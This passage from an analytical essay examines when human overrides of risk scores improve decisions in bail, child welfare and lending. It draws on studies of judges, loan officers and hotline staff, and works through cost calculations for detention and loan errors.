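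The tool would have released some people whom the judge jailed. To estimate how those people would have behaved, the researchers used the near-random assignment of cases to judges, as the New York studies had. Among people below a given score, some judges released nearly everyone and others released fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate (missed court dates or new arrests among released people) against the judge's release rate, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes are missing. They estimated misconduct rates of 13.8% for the defendants whom the tool recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants.

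Among the people the judges released, the misconduct rate was 15.9%. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points compared with the tool's choices at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and that 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

Doing worse than chance means the people a judge jailed were, on average, safer than the people she released. A rough calculation from the overall figures suggests that about 9% of the jailed defendants would have got into trouble, compared with 15.9% of those released. A small error in the 14.7% estimate would change that 9% a great deal. The 69% is also uncertain, with a margin of error of nearly 28 points either way. The 90% is more certain. It stayed at or above 87% when the researchers relied less on extending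 the line, and it rose to 95% when they replaced the city's simple points system with a machine-learning model.

Angelova and colleagues also note that if the court had released everyone, the misconduct rate among released people would have been lower. But because more people would have been released, the number who committed misconduct would have risen from about 13 to about 15 for every 100 people arrested. The main gain from releasing everyone would have been the freedom of about 1,950 more people a year.

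A different goal, such as preventing violence, doesn't seem to explain the judges' decisions. The results were similar whether the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent arrests, or weighted each offence by its estimated cost to society. The judges who predicted better also tended to have smaller racial gaps among defendants who posed the same risk, so the less accurate judges don't seem to have been giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

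Money bail may explain part of the judges' poor record. The study counts a defendant who can't pay as detained, so whether someone goes free depends partly on savings the judge may know nothing about. The weaker judges set money bail more often, and their results were particularly poor when they did. A court could restrict money bail to address this, without taking away the judges' power to override the score.

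### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10%, about six of the 62 judges, beat the tool. Luck doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because judges' performance tended to persist. When a judge's estimated misconduct rate was 1 percentage point higher than the tool's in the first half of their cases, it was on average 0.69 points higher in the second half.

The estimates for individual judges are noisy, so to study what good judges do, Angelova and colleagues used a looser "high-skill" group. It included every judge with an estimated chance of more than 10% of being better than the tool. At the same levels of risk, these judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, so counting overrides would not help a court find its best judges. Both groups also gave similar weight to the facts that the tool used.

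The groups differed in how they used everything else. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the recorded facts, much as Kleinberg and colleagues had done with judges in New York. The weaker judges did worse than the model trained on their decisions, as the New York judges had, but the better judges did better than theirs, so the extra facts they used were helping them.

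The weaker judges were more reluctant than the better ones to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact was a good predictor of misconduct. But they were more willing to release people about whom a pretrial officer had recorded a specific concern, which was a good predictor. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones said they gave more importance to mental health, drug use and financial resources when setting money bail, and less to race. The survey is small and self-reported, but the court records show a similar pattern.

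The weaker judges also overreacted to bad news. After a judge heard the case of a defendant arrested for homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points over that judge's next four shifts. Usually a different judge had released the defendant, and his case was no evidence about the next one. Misconduct did not measurably fall. The weaker judges accounted for the drop, with no significant change among the better ones. Almost all of the drop was among non-white defendants, whose release rate fell by 10 points.

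The better judges may do well partly because they change defendants' behaviour, not only because they predict it better. They were 12.8 percentage points more likely to order pretrial supervision and 9.3 points more likely to set conditions about drugs or alcohol. A defendant in treatment, for example, may come back to court because of the treatment.

The same difficulty arises in parole. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied parole officers in Georgia who could override the level of supervision that a risk score recommended. When officers chose stricter supervision than recommended, fewer people were arrested again. When they chose lighter supervision, rearrests didn't change significantly. The officers may have had useful information that helped them spot people whose risk the score had underestimated. But closer supervision might also have reduced rearrests among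 people chosen at random, so the result doesn't show that the officers had such information.

### A lender that brought people back

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese company that has decided on small-business loans in three ways. Loan officers made the decisions from 2016 to 2020, and a model decided every application alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, newly hired officers have made the final decisions using the model's advice.

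Regulators had capped interest rates, so the model could no longer make a risky loan worthwhile by charging more for it. It refused so many applicants that the business could not grow. The company brought officers back to find acceptable loans among those applicants, not because the model predicted badly.

The model uses more than 20,000 variables. It recommends whether to approve each loan and, even when it recommends refusal, an amount, an interest rate and a term. An officer then talks online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who took the application. The model had recommended refusing 61% of about 18,500 loans that officers approved in 2024. The officers' average loan was about 162,000 yuan over 25 months at 14.5% interest, while the model recommended about 127,000 yuan over 17 months at 18.2%.

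Chen and colleagues compared the actual profit on each loan with the estimated profit under the model's terms. On average, the officers' changes reduced profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent. The median change was almost zero, and officers did better than the model's terms on 52% of loans. The average was lower because a minority of very bad decisions lost far more than the officers' best decisions gained.

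The comparison has a serious weakness, because nobody knows how these borrowers would have behaved on the model's terms. Chen and colleagues assumed that they would have repaid in the same proportion. Miao Liu, who has studied how loan officers use soft information, objected to this assumption in slides discussing *The Value of Man in AI + Man*. Liu pointed out that the most harmful override is one in which the larger or longer loan causes the default. If an officer doubles a loan and the borrower can't keep up, the calculation assumes a default on the model's smaller loan too, which the borrower might have repaid. The assumption can also favour the model. Some people who repaid at 14.5% would have defaulted at 18.2%, but the calculation counts them as paying the higher interest.

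The comparison also covers only approved loans. If officers turned down good applicants whom the model would have accepted, the lost profit isn't counted. For the 61% of loans that the model would have refused, the main calculation compares two sets of terms, even though the alternative was no loan. The company hired officers to make such loans, so the loss of 0.5% doesn't show whether hiring them was a good idea.

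### When the loan officers did better

The differences between loans are more useful than the average. Chen and colleagues compared each officer's decisions with the same officer's other decisions, so the results in this table don't come from some officers simply being better than others. The last column shows how much better or worse the officer's contribution was than on other loans, in percentage points of the money lent:

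| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in contribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Soft information** | | |
| Long written comments | 27% | +0.5 |
| Comments on suppliers or customers | 2% | +0.5 |
| Family willing to support the borrower | 8% | +0.9 |
| Explanation of a lawsuit | 8% | +0.6 |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | 34% | +0.2 |
| **Personal ties and targets** | | |
| Officer and borrower from the same hometown | 5% | −1.1 |
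| Rate no higher than a colleague had suggested | 17% | −0.9 |
| Officer behind colleagues in number of approvals | 55% | −0.7 |
| Last working hour on Friday | 3% | −0.6 |
| **Complexity and fatigue** | | |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38% | −1.4 |
| Officer has little experience of the industry | 22% | −0.7 |
| Busiest hours of the day | 26% | −0.2 |
| Half hour before dinner | 8% | −0.4 |

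The officers' comments include examples of soft information. One applicant had a lawsuit pending, but he was the plaintiff. Another had a son willing to help pay the interest. A third received credit from a large company to pay his suppliers, and the details did not appear in his online credit report. Each fact changes the meaning of something in the file or fills a gap in it, and the officer could learn it by asking.

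Liu warns that the method probably exaggerates the value of soft information. An officer who hears a reassuring explanation is more likely to approve the loan, so the study includes only the cases where the explanation persuaded someone. In the results on personal ties, a shared hometown is a plausible sign of favouritism, but a low interest rate is weaker evidence because it cuts profit whatever the officer's reason for offering it.

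The largest loss came on applicants who already had loans elsewhere. For these applicants, an officer has to work out which lender would be repaid first and whether the business can carry all its debts, mostly from facts already on record. In the car-loan experiment in *Rise of the Machines*, people were also weakest on complicated loans. Overall, complexity and fatigue explained more of the variation in the officers' results than soft information and personal incentives combined.

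In July 2024 the company changed how it evaluated officers. Their bonuses had depended heavily on how many loans they approved, and a screen in the meeting room showed everyone's progress. The new policy gave equal weight to the number of approvals and the default rate on loans from the previous 12 months. After the change, long comments, family support and explanations of lawsuits were linked to larger gains. Hometown ties and Friday afternoons no longer did significant harm, but falling behind colleagues still did.

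However, complexity hurt the officers' results more than before, and the effects of fatigue became significant only under the new policy. Chen and colleagues think that officers were concentrating harder and tiring sooner. The whole company changed its policy on the same day, so there is no comparison group, and growing experience or a changing economy could explain some of the difference. Still, the results suggest that a lender that pays for careful overrides should also give its officers fewer cases.

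### Where private knowledge runs out

A randomised experiment gives a more favourable picture of human discretion, without having to guess what would have happened under a model's terms. In *Machine plus man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) studied trade credit, in which a supplier delivers goods and lets the customer pay later. According to their 2019 draft, the 428 suppliers used a platform that scored nearly 500,000 customers and recommended a credit limit for each. Half of the suppliers, chosen at random, got a slider to adjust the limit up or down based on their own knowledge. The others could still depart from the recommendation, but had no slider.

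Suppliers with the slider increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18% more than the others did. Their customers' payment records and credit scores then improved more. The suppliers didn't lend more in total, so the gain came from moving credit between customers.

The improvement in credit risk was limited to private firms that had neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. For private firms with a social media presence, suppliers with the slider did no better than those without it. A supplier's private knowledge seems to have mattered only where the platform had very little information about the customer. Soft information may not remain a human advantage, because a model can use a fact once an organisation routinely records it. Angelova and colleagues suggest that the tool itself include the facts that good judges rely on.

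Suppliers with the slider took on worse credit risks when they were competing for a customer, but they also received more orders later. They may have accepted the risk to win business, so late payments alone can't show that those overrides were mistakes. The Chinese officers' targets also led them to approve more loans, but the extra approvals helped the officers earn bonuses and apparently cost the company money.

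The suppliers may also have had better information than the Chinese officers. A supplier often deals with the same customer for years and bears the loss if the customer doesn't pay, whereas the officers met each applicant once, for half an hour. However, the experiment was short and trade credit differs from an ordinary loan, so the results don't show that bank staff would do as well with a slider.

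### Catching a wrong score

People may also be a useful safeguard when the tool goes wrong. The clearest example comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which in August 2016 began giving its child welfare hotline staff a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to children named in a call. Staff used the score in deciding whether to investigate, and they needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation in the highest-risk cases.

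A technical fault then made the system read some facts about a family's history as zero, so some scores were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and checked how staff had responded to the wrong ones. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff investigated nearly 60% of the cases whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. The investigations mostly supported their choice, as more than half of the investigated families with understated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

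Staff found it harder to catch scores that were too high than scores that were too low. They investigated 66% of all the cases that the system marked as needing a supervisor's approval to drop, and 57% of those marked by mistake. Below the top of the scale, overstated scores made little difference to whether staff investigated.

The staff did take the tool into account. After it arrived, they investigated more high-scoring families and fewer low-scoring ones, while the total stayed at about 45% of cases. They could also overrule a wrong score without knowing it was wrong, because they heard the call themselves and could open the county's records, where the missing history still appeared. Someone who reads a file full of earlier reports will worry about the family even if the score is low.

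De-Arteaga and colleagues think it also helped that these employees had learned the job before the score existed. Staff who join later may never learn to read the records as well, and might be less able to notice the next fault. A county could reduce that risk by having new employees decide some practice cases before they see a score.

People catch errors less reliably when they have little other information. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) had 292 people predict how others had scored on a maths test. The participants were ETH Zurich students working from short personal profiles, according to Sele and Chugunova's summary on Oxford Law Blogs. They could take advice from a statistical model or from another person, and the experimenters had made the two sources almost identical. When participants had to accept the advice unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the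 time. When they could adjust it, this share rose by 7 percentage points.

Participants' adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust the advice that was furthest from the truth, and when they did, their changes tended to be smaller, so the adjustments gave little protection against the largest errors. Participants probably couldn't tell badly wrong estimates from good ones because they had only a short profile to check them against. They were students with no professional training and little at stake, so experienced staff might do better, but a bank analyst who sees only the score and a summary is in a similar position.

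Letting people adjust a model's advice can therefore make them more willing to use the model while making the results worse. Participants who could adjust the advice also reported more confidence in their predictions, so an organisation that judged its system by staff satisfaction would miss the problem.

### Restricting who may override, or why

To keep the good overrides and lose the bad ones, an organisation can limit who may override or which reasons it will accept. The best evidence for limiting who may override comes from the city with 62 judges. Misconduct rates in the weaker judges' cases were 3.5 percentage points higher than the tool's, while those in the better judges' cases were 1.5 points lower. If only the weaker judges had been made to follow the tool, misconduct would have fallen in their cases without rising in the others'.

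It is hard to identify the judges who improve on the score. Judges in the study decided about 600 cases each on average, which was too few to rate most of them reliably. Years of experience, a law degree and political affiliation did not help predict which judges were in the better group. The only useful predictor was a career in the police, which lowered the likelihood that a judge was in that group, but no court should rank its judges on that alone. Most counties have far fewer judges and cases than this city. A large lender is better placed because it can assign applications at random, track repayments and move employees to other work.

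Selecting good officers also doesn't make their decisions consistent. The Chinese officers' results changed with the hour, the applicant and the bonus scheme, even when Chen and colleagues compared each officer's decisions only with that officer's other decisions. A lender can reduce some of this variation by reassigning an application when the officer and the borrower share a hometown, or by limiting the number of decisions an officer makes in an hour. Instructions may help too. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question a model's recommendations.

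It is easier to limit judges' reasons for overruling the score, and a court can do so without ranking the judges. It could tell judges not to detain someone merely for lacking a telephone, or require them to look at a defendant's finances before setting money bail, as Angelova and colleagues propose. But a judge can write down an acceptable reason, such as Kentucky's "flight risk", and act on another. Rules also can't make judges more skilled. All the judges in the city study could read the pretrial officers' warnings, and some still gave them too little weight.

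This approach works best when the reason is a specific fact that a second person can check. For example, the system may show no earlier reports about a family when the file contains several, the applicant may be the plaintiff in a lawsuit, not the defendant, or a son may have agreed in writing to help with the payments. A rule requiring such a reason would have allowed the Allegheny staff to act on the missing history, and would have given a loan officer no excuse for favouring someone from the same town. But it would rule out some useful judgments that are hard to prove, such as a supplier's sense that a customer runs a business well. That loss matters when the customer is one of the very private firms that Costello and colleagues studied.

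Most courts would do better to start by limiting the reasons for which judges can override the score, because courts rarely have the data to tell good judges from lucky ones. A large lender could use both approaches, and could compare them by randomly assigning staff to one or the other, which none of these studies did. It would also help if judges and lending staff recorded the specific fact behind each override. After a few years, the court or lender could check which facts had pointed to a mistake in the score, and who had been good at finding them.

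## How the cost of each error decides which cases need a person

A lender can use simple arithmetic to decide which applications a person should check. The calculation uses the model's estimate of risk, the cost of each kind of mistake, and a realistic estimate of how much a reviewer improves the result. Checking every application would mean paying for many reviews that change nothing, but without any reviews the lender would make mistakes that a phone call could have prevented.

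### The cut-off for an adverse decision

Let p be the defendant's risk and L the loss ratio (the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative), and let one false negative cost 1 unit:

1. Release turns out to be a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p.
2. Detention turns out to be a mistake with probability 1 − p, and that mistake costs L, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × L.
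3. Detention is therefore the cheaper choice when p is greater than (1 − p) × L, which is the same as p > L/(1 + L).

The table applies this to a defendant with a 40% risk, roughly the rearrest rate in the PSA's highest category in New Mexico:

| Loss ratio | Cut-off | Expected cost of release | Expected cost of detention | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.40 | 0.15 | Detention |
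| 1 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.60 | Release |
| 3 | 75% | 0.40 | 1.80 | Release |

Two judges who agree on the 40% can therefore disagree about jailing the man, and a better model would not settle their disagreement. In Dane County, the judge did better than the PSA alone at loss ratios of 1.78 and above (cut-offs of 64% and above).

Any fixed cut-off implies a loss ratio, even if nobody deliberately chose one. A court that detains everyone above 25% risk is treating a wrongful detention as one third as bad as a wrongful release.

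### When a review pays for itself

Suppose a lender earns $600 if a borrower repays and loses $5,400 if the borrower defaults. Refusing a borrower who would have repaid costs the lender $600, so the loss ratio is 600/5,400, or one ninth. This puts the cut-off at a 10% risk of default, where approving and refusing both have an expected cost of $540.

A model working alone would approve applicants below 10% and refuse those above. Below the cut-off, its expected error cost is p × $5,400, because its only possible mistake is a default. Above the cut-off, it is (1 − p) × $600, because its only possible mistake is a lost customer. If a review costs $40 and removes a fraction r of the expected error cost, the lender should send the case to a person when:

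r × expected error cost > $40

If reviewers remove 20% of the error cost, the expected error cost must exceed $200 to justify a review. Approved applicants reach that level at a default risk of 3.7% (200/5,400). Refused applicants stay above it until their chance of repayment falls to 200/600, a default risk of 66.7%.

| Share of error cost that reviewers remove | Error cost at which review breaks even | Risk range in which review pays |
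|---|---|---|
| 20% | $200 | About 3.7% to 66.7% |
| 10% | $400 | About 7.4% to 33.3% |
| 0% | None | Never |

If reviewers remove less than about 7.4% (40/540) of the error cost, it is not worth paying them to review any application, even one exactly at the cut-off.

Preventing 20% of defaults takes some skill. If a lender approves 100 applicants who each have a 5% risk of default, about five will default, at a total cost of $27,000. A reviewer who spots one of the five and refuses nobody else saves $5,400, and the 100 reviews cost $4,000. If she also turns away three good borrowers, the lender loses another $1,800 and ends up $400 worse off than it would have been without her.

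The value of r also varies from case to case. The staff at the Chinese lender did well when an applicant could explain a lawsuit and badly when the applicant had several other loans, so assigning cases by a single average r would give them some of the wrong ones. For bail judges whose overrides are no better than chance, r is zero or less at every level of risk. Rambachan's proposal to let an algorithm decide the cases that judges tend to misjudge follows the same logic.

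A reviewer usually needs new information to make r positive. *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (Cortes-Gomez, Dulce Rubio and colleagues, 2026) studies programmes that use risk scores to decide who gets help, and points out that even the true probabilities would leave some mistakes. If a group of applicants has a true risk of 10%, one in ten will default, and the score can't show which one. An analyst who rereads the same file faces the same limit, though she may catch errors in a poor model. If she phones the applicant's employer, she may learn something that helps distinguish the applicant who will default from the other nine.

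Courts seldom have a price for a review, but their hours are limited. A judge with time for 20 careful hearings a day should give them to the 20 cases where a hearing is likely to prevent the most harm. These may not be the cases with the riskiest defendants, since a hearing adds little if the right decision is already clear.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

The idea of a machine that can leave a case unclassified is much older than today's risk tools. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits the cost-based version to Chow, whose *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for a pattern recognition system that may reject a case instead of classifying it. In the simplest version, every error costs the same and a rejection has a fixed, smaller cost. The system rejects a case when the expected cost of its best guess is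 higher than the cost of rejecting.

A system can therefore make fewer errors by passing more cases to a person. Chow showed that the error rate can be calculated from how often the system does this at different thresholds. In principle, a lender could use this to estimate its errors without seeing how refused applicants would have behaved. But the calculation relies on the model's probabilities being right, which is hard to check when those outcomes are missing.

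Chow's rule includes a cost for rejection but doesn't specify what happens to the rejected case. If the lender in the example counted only the $40 fee, it would in effect assume that its reviewers never make mistakes. Review would then seem worthwhile for every applicant with a risk between 0.7% and 93.3%, which is almost everyone.

Learning-to-defer models address this weakness by also using records of how well people decide. Suppose the model is wrong 30% of the time on one kind of application and the analyst 40%, while on another kind the model is wrong 10% of the time and the analyst 2%. A rule based only on the model's uncertainty would send the analyst the first kind, where she is wrong more often than the model, while a model that has learned to defer would send her the second.

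The method needs cases in which researchers know both what the person decided and what the right decision was. Because of selective labels, bail and lending records often don't show the right decision. The performance of the people making the decisions can also change. The Chinese officers' results changed when their bonuses changed, so a model that had learned when to defer to them under the old policy could have been wrong under the new one.

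An example from medicine shows how small the human share can be. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a system for placing kidneys from deceased donors. Offering a kidney out of the usual order can save it from going to waste, but it passes over people higher on the waiting list. The system settles 93.5% of placement decisions with explicit medical criteria learned from data, and refers the other 6.5% to a person or a more complex model. It also compares its learned rules with published clinical research, because doctors' past decisions were not necessarily the right ones. We would still need to know whether people decide the referred cases better than the system would.

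### Whether the decision changes the outcome

A PSA score describes what is likely to happen if a judge releases someone, but not how much cash bail would change that. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue that a good decision needs both pieces of information. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of a new arrest if released without cash bail, and cash bail would lower the first man's risk to 10% but the second man's only to 38%. They would get the same risk score, although cash bail would reduce the risk far more in the first case.

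The paper sorts defendants into four types. The last two columns show two invented groups of 100 people:

| Type | New arrest if released? | New arrest with cash bail? | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | 60 | 50 |
| Backlash | No | Yes | 0 | 10 |
| Preventable | Yes | No | 10 | 20 |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes | 30 | 20 |

A "backlash" case might be someone who loses his job while in jail and later steals. In both groups, police would arrest 40 people if the judge released everyone and 30 if the judge set cash bail for everyone. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so a court could not tell from any records which group it has.

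Imai and colleagues get around this by assuming that the value of a decision is the sum of two separate parts, one for the actual outcome and one for what would have happened otherwise. The second part can represent regret, such as regret at jailing someone who would have caused no trouble. With this assumption, a court needs only the two overall rates, 40% and 30%, not the number of people of each type.

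In the simplest version, cash bail is worthwhile when it is expected to prevent more harm than it causes. Suppose that setting cash bail does 20% as much harm as a new crime. It is then worthwhile for the first man, whose risk falls by 30 percentage points, but not for the second, whose risk falls by 2. A decision based on the risk score alone would impose it on both, since their 40% risk is higher than 20%. That decision leaves out the harm from crimes committed after cash bail is set.

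The paper applies these ideas to a randomised trial of the PSA in four Utah counties, with 9,855 first arrests. Utah judges made the first bail decision from written files without a hearing, and the researchers obtained those files, including the police officers' accounts. They could compare people with similar files who got different decisions to estimate how each person would have behaved under the other decision. This works only if nothing missing from the files affected both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour, which is easier to believe in Utah than in a court where judges meet defendants.

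The Utah judges were much harsher than the PSA, whereas the Dane County judge was more lenient. Without the PSA, the Utah judges set cash bail against its recommendation in 52.7% of all cases. When they saw the PSA, this fell to 46.1%, and the share of people released without cash bail rose from about 18% to 24%. Whether that was an improvement depends on how harmful a policymaker considers each kind of error. The more harm they think cash bail does, the stronger the case for showing judges the PSA. Considering what happens after cash bail is set could change which arrangement did better, or leave no clear answer.

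Imai and colleagues developed a way to evaluate decisions, not a triage score for judges to use. Harvard Impact Labs' *Triage Scores* describes planned field tests in plea bargaining and legal aid. The legal aid test, in Philadelphia, would direct lawyers' time to child custody clients who are likely to succeed only with one-to-one help. This comes close to case division, because the scarce resource is a person's attention. A bank could likewise send its analysts the applications where a review is most likely to improve the decision.

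A court may also have cheaper options than cash bail. *Toward an Optimal Bail System* (Yang, 2018) cites research in New York City in which text message reminders reduced missed court dates by 21%. For someone with a 40% risk of missing court, the same reduction would lower the risk to about 32% without jailing anyone.

### What wrongful detention costs

The harm from a false negative in bail depends heavily on which outcome the court is trying to prevent. In *The US Pretrial System*, Dobbie and Yang (2021) report that among felony defendants in the 75 largest US counties in 2009, 17% of those released missed a court date, but only 3% had still not returned after a year. Police arrested 16% for a new crime within a year, about half of them for misdemeanours. A loss ratio based on violent crime would therefore be badly wrong for most of the failures a court sees.

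Researchers have measured some of the harm of pretrial detention by comparing defendants who happened to come before strict or lenient judges. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018), in *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, found that detention makes a conviction more likely, mainly because more people plead guilty. It also reduces formal employment and has no detectable net effect on future crime. Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson (2016), in *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention*, warn that innocent people may plead guilty to minor charges to get out of jail, in which case a mistaken bail decision leads to a mistaken conviction.

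According to Brookings' *The economic costs of pretrial detention*, people detained in Miami and Philadelphia were 9.4 percentage points less likely to have a job three to four years after the bail hearing. The estimate has a standard error of 5.7 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from about zero to 20 points. Dobbie and Yang (2021) explain that such estimates describe "marginal" defendants, those on whom judges disagree. A small change in the cut-off would affect these defendants, so the estimates are useful for setting it. They are much less informative about defendants whom nearly every judge would detain.

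Yang's slides turn these effects into a partial calculation for one detained defendant:

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Lost freedom | $158 to $2,015 |
| Lost earnings | $18,960 |
| Lost tax credits and unemployment benefits | $10,041 |
| Jail costs for 14.4 days | $288 |
| Net increase in future crime | $26,123 to $70,104 |
| Fewer missed court dates | −$185 |
| **Net cost** | **$55,385 to $101,223** |

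The largest item is the least certain, because the published study found no detectable net effect on crime. *Research roundup*, by the Prison Policy Initiative, a group that campaigns against mass incarceration, cites some evidence of an increase in crime. In Harris County, Texas, people held for at least a week on misdemeanour charges faced 11% more new misdemeanour charges within a month of their bail hearings than people who were released. The lost benefits are a different problem, because they are a loss to the defendant but save the government money.

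Without those two items, the net cost is still about $19,000 to $21,000. Yang values a missed court date at $1,185, so on these figures detaining a marginal defendant would not be worth it even if he were certain to miss court otherwise. Someone who thinks missed hearings do more damage, for example by delaying justice for victims, would have to value each one many times higher to reverse this result.

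Lost freedom is one of the smallest items in the table. If that figure also covers 14.4 days, Yang values a day in jail at $11 to $140. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson asked people to compare time in jail with being the victim of a crime. The median respondent thought one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers were similar across race, gender and social class, and among people who had been in jail or had been victims of crime.

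Stevenson and Mayson use these answers in a stricter test than L/(1 + L), which counts the harm of jail only when detention was a mistake. Jail also harms people who would have committed a crime if released. Stevenson and Mayson read US law as requiring detention to prevent more harm than it causes, with the detainee's own suffering counted in full. The break-even risk is then the harm of detention divided by the harm of the crime. If detention is half as bad as the crime, the cut-off is 50% under the stricter test and 33% under L/(1 + L).

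By that test, a judge could jail someone for a month only if doing so was expected to prevent harm equal to an aggravated assault. Only 2.5% of defendants in COMPAS's highest risk group were arrested for a violent offence within a month, so a court would have to jail 40 of them for a month each to prevent one such arrest. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing tool can identify people whose detention would be justified on these grounds.

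Arrests undercount crimes, but this is unlikely to close the gap. Even if only one violent offence in four led to an arrest, the risk would be about 10%. A more serious objection is that people are comparing imagined experiences, and may not know how they would feel about either. Arguably, too, the liberty of someone credibly accused of threatening a particular person should count for less than that person's safety. Stevenson and Mayson admit this intuition is strong, but find it very hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence.

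### What a refused borrower loses

In the loan example, the $600 cost of a wrongful refusal counts only the lender's loss. The borrower loses whatever the loan would have been worth to her beyond what she would have paid for it. This may be close to nothing if another bank approves her the next day, or a great deal if she needed the money to repair the van she uses for work. McKay adds that loans to responsible applicants help the wider economy.

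If a refusal costs the borrower $1,200 on top of the lender's $600, the total cost of a false positive is $1,800 and the cut-off rises from 10% to 25%. A lender that considers only its own profit would refuse everyone whose risk of default falls between those two levels, even though approving them would do less harm overall. But default can hurt borrowers too, through debt collection or a damaged credit record. If it costs the borrower another $5,400, the cut-off falls to about 14%.

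These borrower costs are invented. Real ones are harder to measure than the cost of detention because lenders don't see what happens to the people they refuse. Researchers could compare applicants just above and just below a lender's cut-off and follow both groups' earnings and debts. The result would depend partly on how easily people could borrow elsewhere, so a figure from one market might not apply to another.

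### Who pays for the error, and who can undo it

| Error | Who bears most of the cost | Who sees it | What can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless detention | The defendant and family | Usually nobody | A later hearing can end it, but can't restore a lost job |
| Release that goes wrong | The court or a crime victim | The court, and sometimes the press | A new date can replace a missed hearing, but nothing undoes a violent crime |
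| Refusal of a good borrower | The borrower and the lender | Usually nobody | Another lender, or a second application |
| Loan that ends in default | The lender and the borrower | The lender | Repayment plans or the sale of collateral |

A lender loses money on both kinds of error, so it has some reason to look for good borrowers among the people it refuses. It can do this by approving a random sample of them. In the loan example, each approval at 15% risk has an expected loss of $300, so a test with 100 such applicants would cost about $30,000. The lender would learn whether its estimates were right, and could ask its reviewers to predict which of the 100 would repay.

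Judges get more blame for releases that go wrong than for needless detentions, so a judge may give needless detention much less weight, relative to a bad release, than the public would. Sending her more cases would then lead to more detention even if she predicted risk perfectly. A court that wants human review to protect defendants must give the reviewer a reason to care about needless detentions.

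The timing of a review matters most when errors cause harm quickly. If a single day in jail is as bad as a burglary, a review after a week comes too late to prevent most of the harm to someone who should have been released at once. A review before detention is therefore worth more than one afterwards with the same accuracy and cost. A wrongly refused borrower can often wait a few days for a second opinion, so a lender may be able to review only the refusals that applicants challenge.

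### Whether higher stakes call for a person

Higher stakes can justify human review in more cases. If both costs in the loan example are ten times higher, a repaid loan earns $6,000 and a default loses $54,000. The loss ratio is the same, so the cut-off stays at 10%, but reviewers who remove 20% of the error cost are now worth their $40 for any applicant with a risk of default between about 0.4% and 96.7%.

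Higher stakes therefore justify more review by people who improve decisions, but they also make bad review more expensive. In the original example, a reviewer who adds 5% to the error cost causes a $27 loss on an application at the cut-off, and a $270 loss when the stakes are ten times higher. The same stakes would also justify spending more on a better model or on checking its input data. High stakes make accuracy more valuable whatever its source, so they are not enough on their own to justify using a person.

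A person may be needed because they can take account of costs that nobody has measured. Suppose two defendants both have a 60% risk, but one is the only carer for a disabled child. If the loss ratio is 1 for the first defendant and 3 for the carer, the cut-offs are 50% and 75%, so the judge should detain the first and release the carer. This argument holds only if the judge learns about the child and gives that fact a weight that others could defend.

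Another reason to involve a person is that a person can hear an objection and correct a mistake before it does lasting harm. This supports giving people a quick way to challenge a decision, especially one that is hard to reverse. A model could still make the initial decisions, with a person hearing only the challenges. But that arrangement fails people who don't know that a mistake has occurred, or who can't explain it from a jail cell.

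The third reason concerns errors that repeat. Suppose a court system has 10,000 cases a year. With a single model, there is a 5% chance of a fault that would wrongly detain 2,000 people. With 100 judges, each has an independent 5% chance of a bad habit that would wrongly detain 20 people. The expected number of wrongful detentions is 100 either way, but with the judges the actual number will usually be near 100, whereas with the model it will be either zero or 2,000.

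The formulas for the cut-off and for review use averages, so they wrongly treat these two systems as equal when harm grows faster than the number of errors, as when 2,000 extra detainees overcrowd a jail or many bad loans at once bankrupt a lender. Shared errors can also harm the same person repeatedly. If three lenders each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly refusing a good borrower, the chance that all three refuse her is 0.8%, but it rises to 20% if they all use the same model and cut-off.

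Judges' errors are also partly correlated. The New York judges tended to give too much weight to the current charge, so a defendant could not count on a different judge to avoid that mistake. And people can fix a model's fault once they notice it.

Noticing a fault in a model may take far fewer people than deciding every case. If the fault affects 2,000 of 10,000 cases, a random sample of 50 is almost certain to include several of them. At $40 per case, checking the sample costs $2,000, while checking all 10,000 costs $400,000. The reviewers must still be able to recognise the fault from the original records, and a small sample could easily miss a fault that affects only a handful of people. Even so, the risk of repeated errors is mainly a reason to have skilled people monitor a model, and only sometimes a reason to have a person decide each case.

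## How the social setting of a decision limits what a prediction can settle

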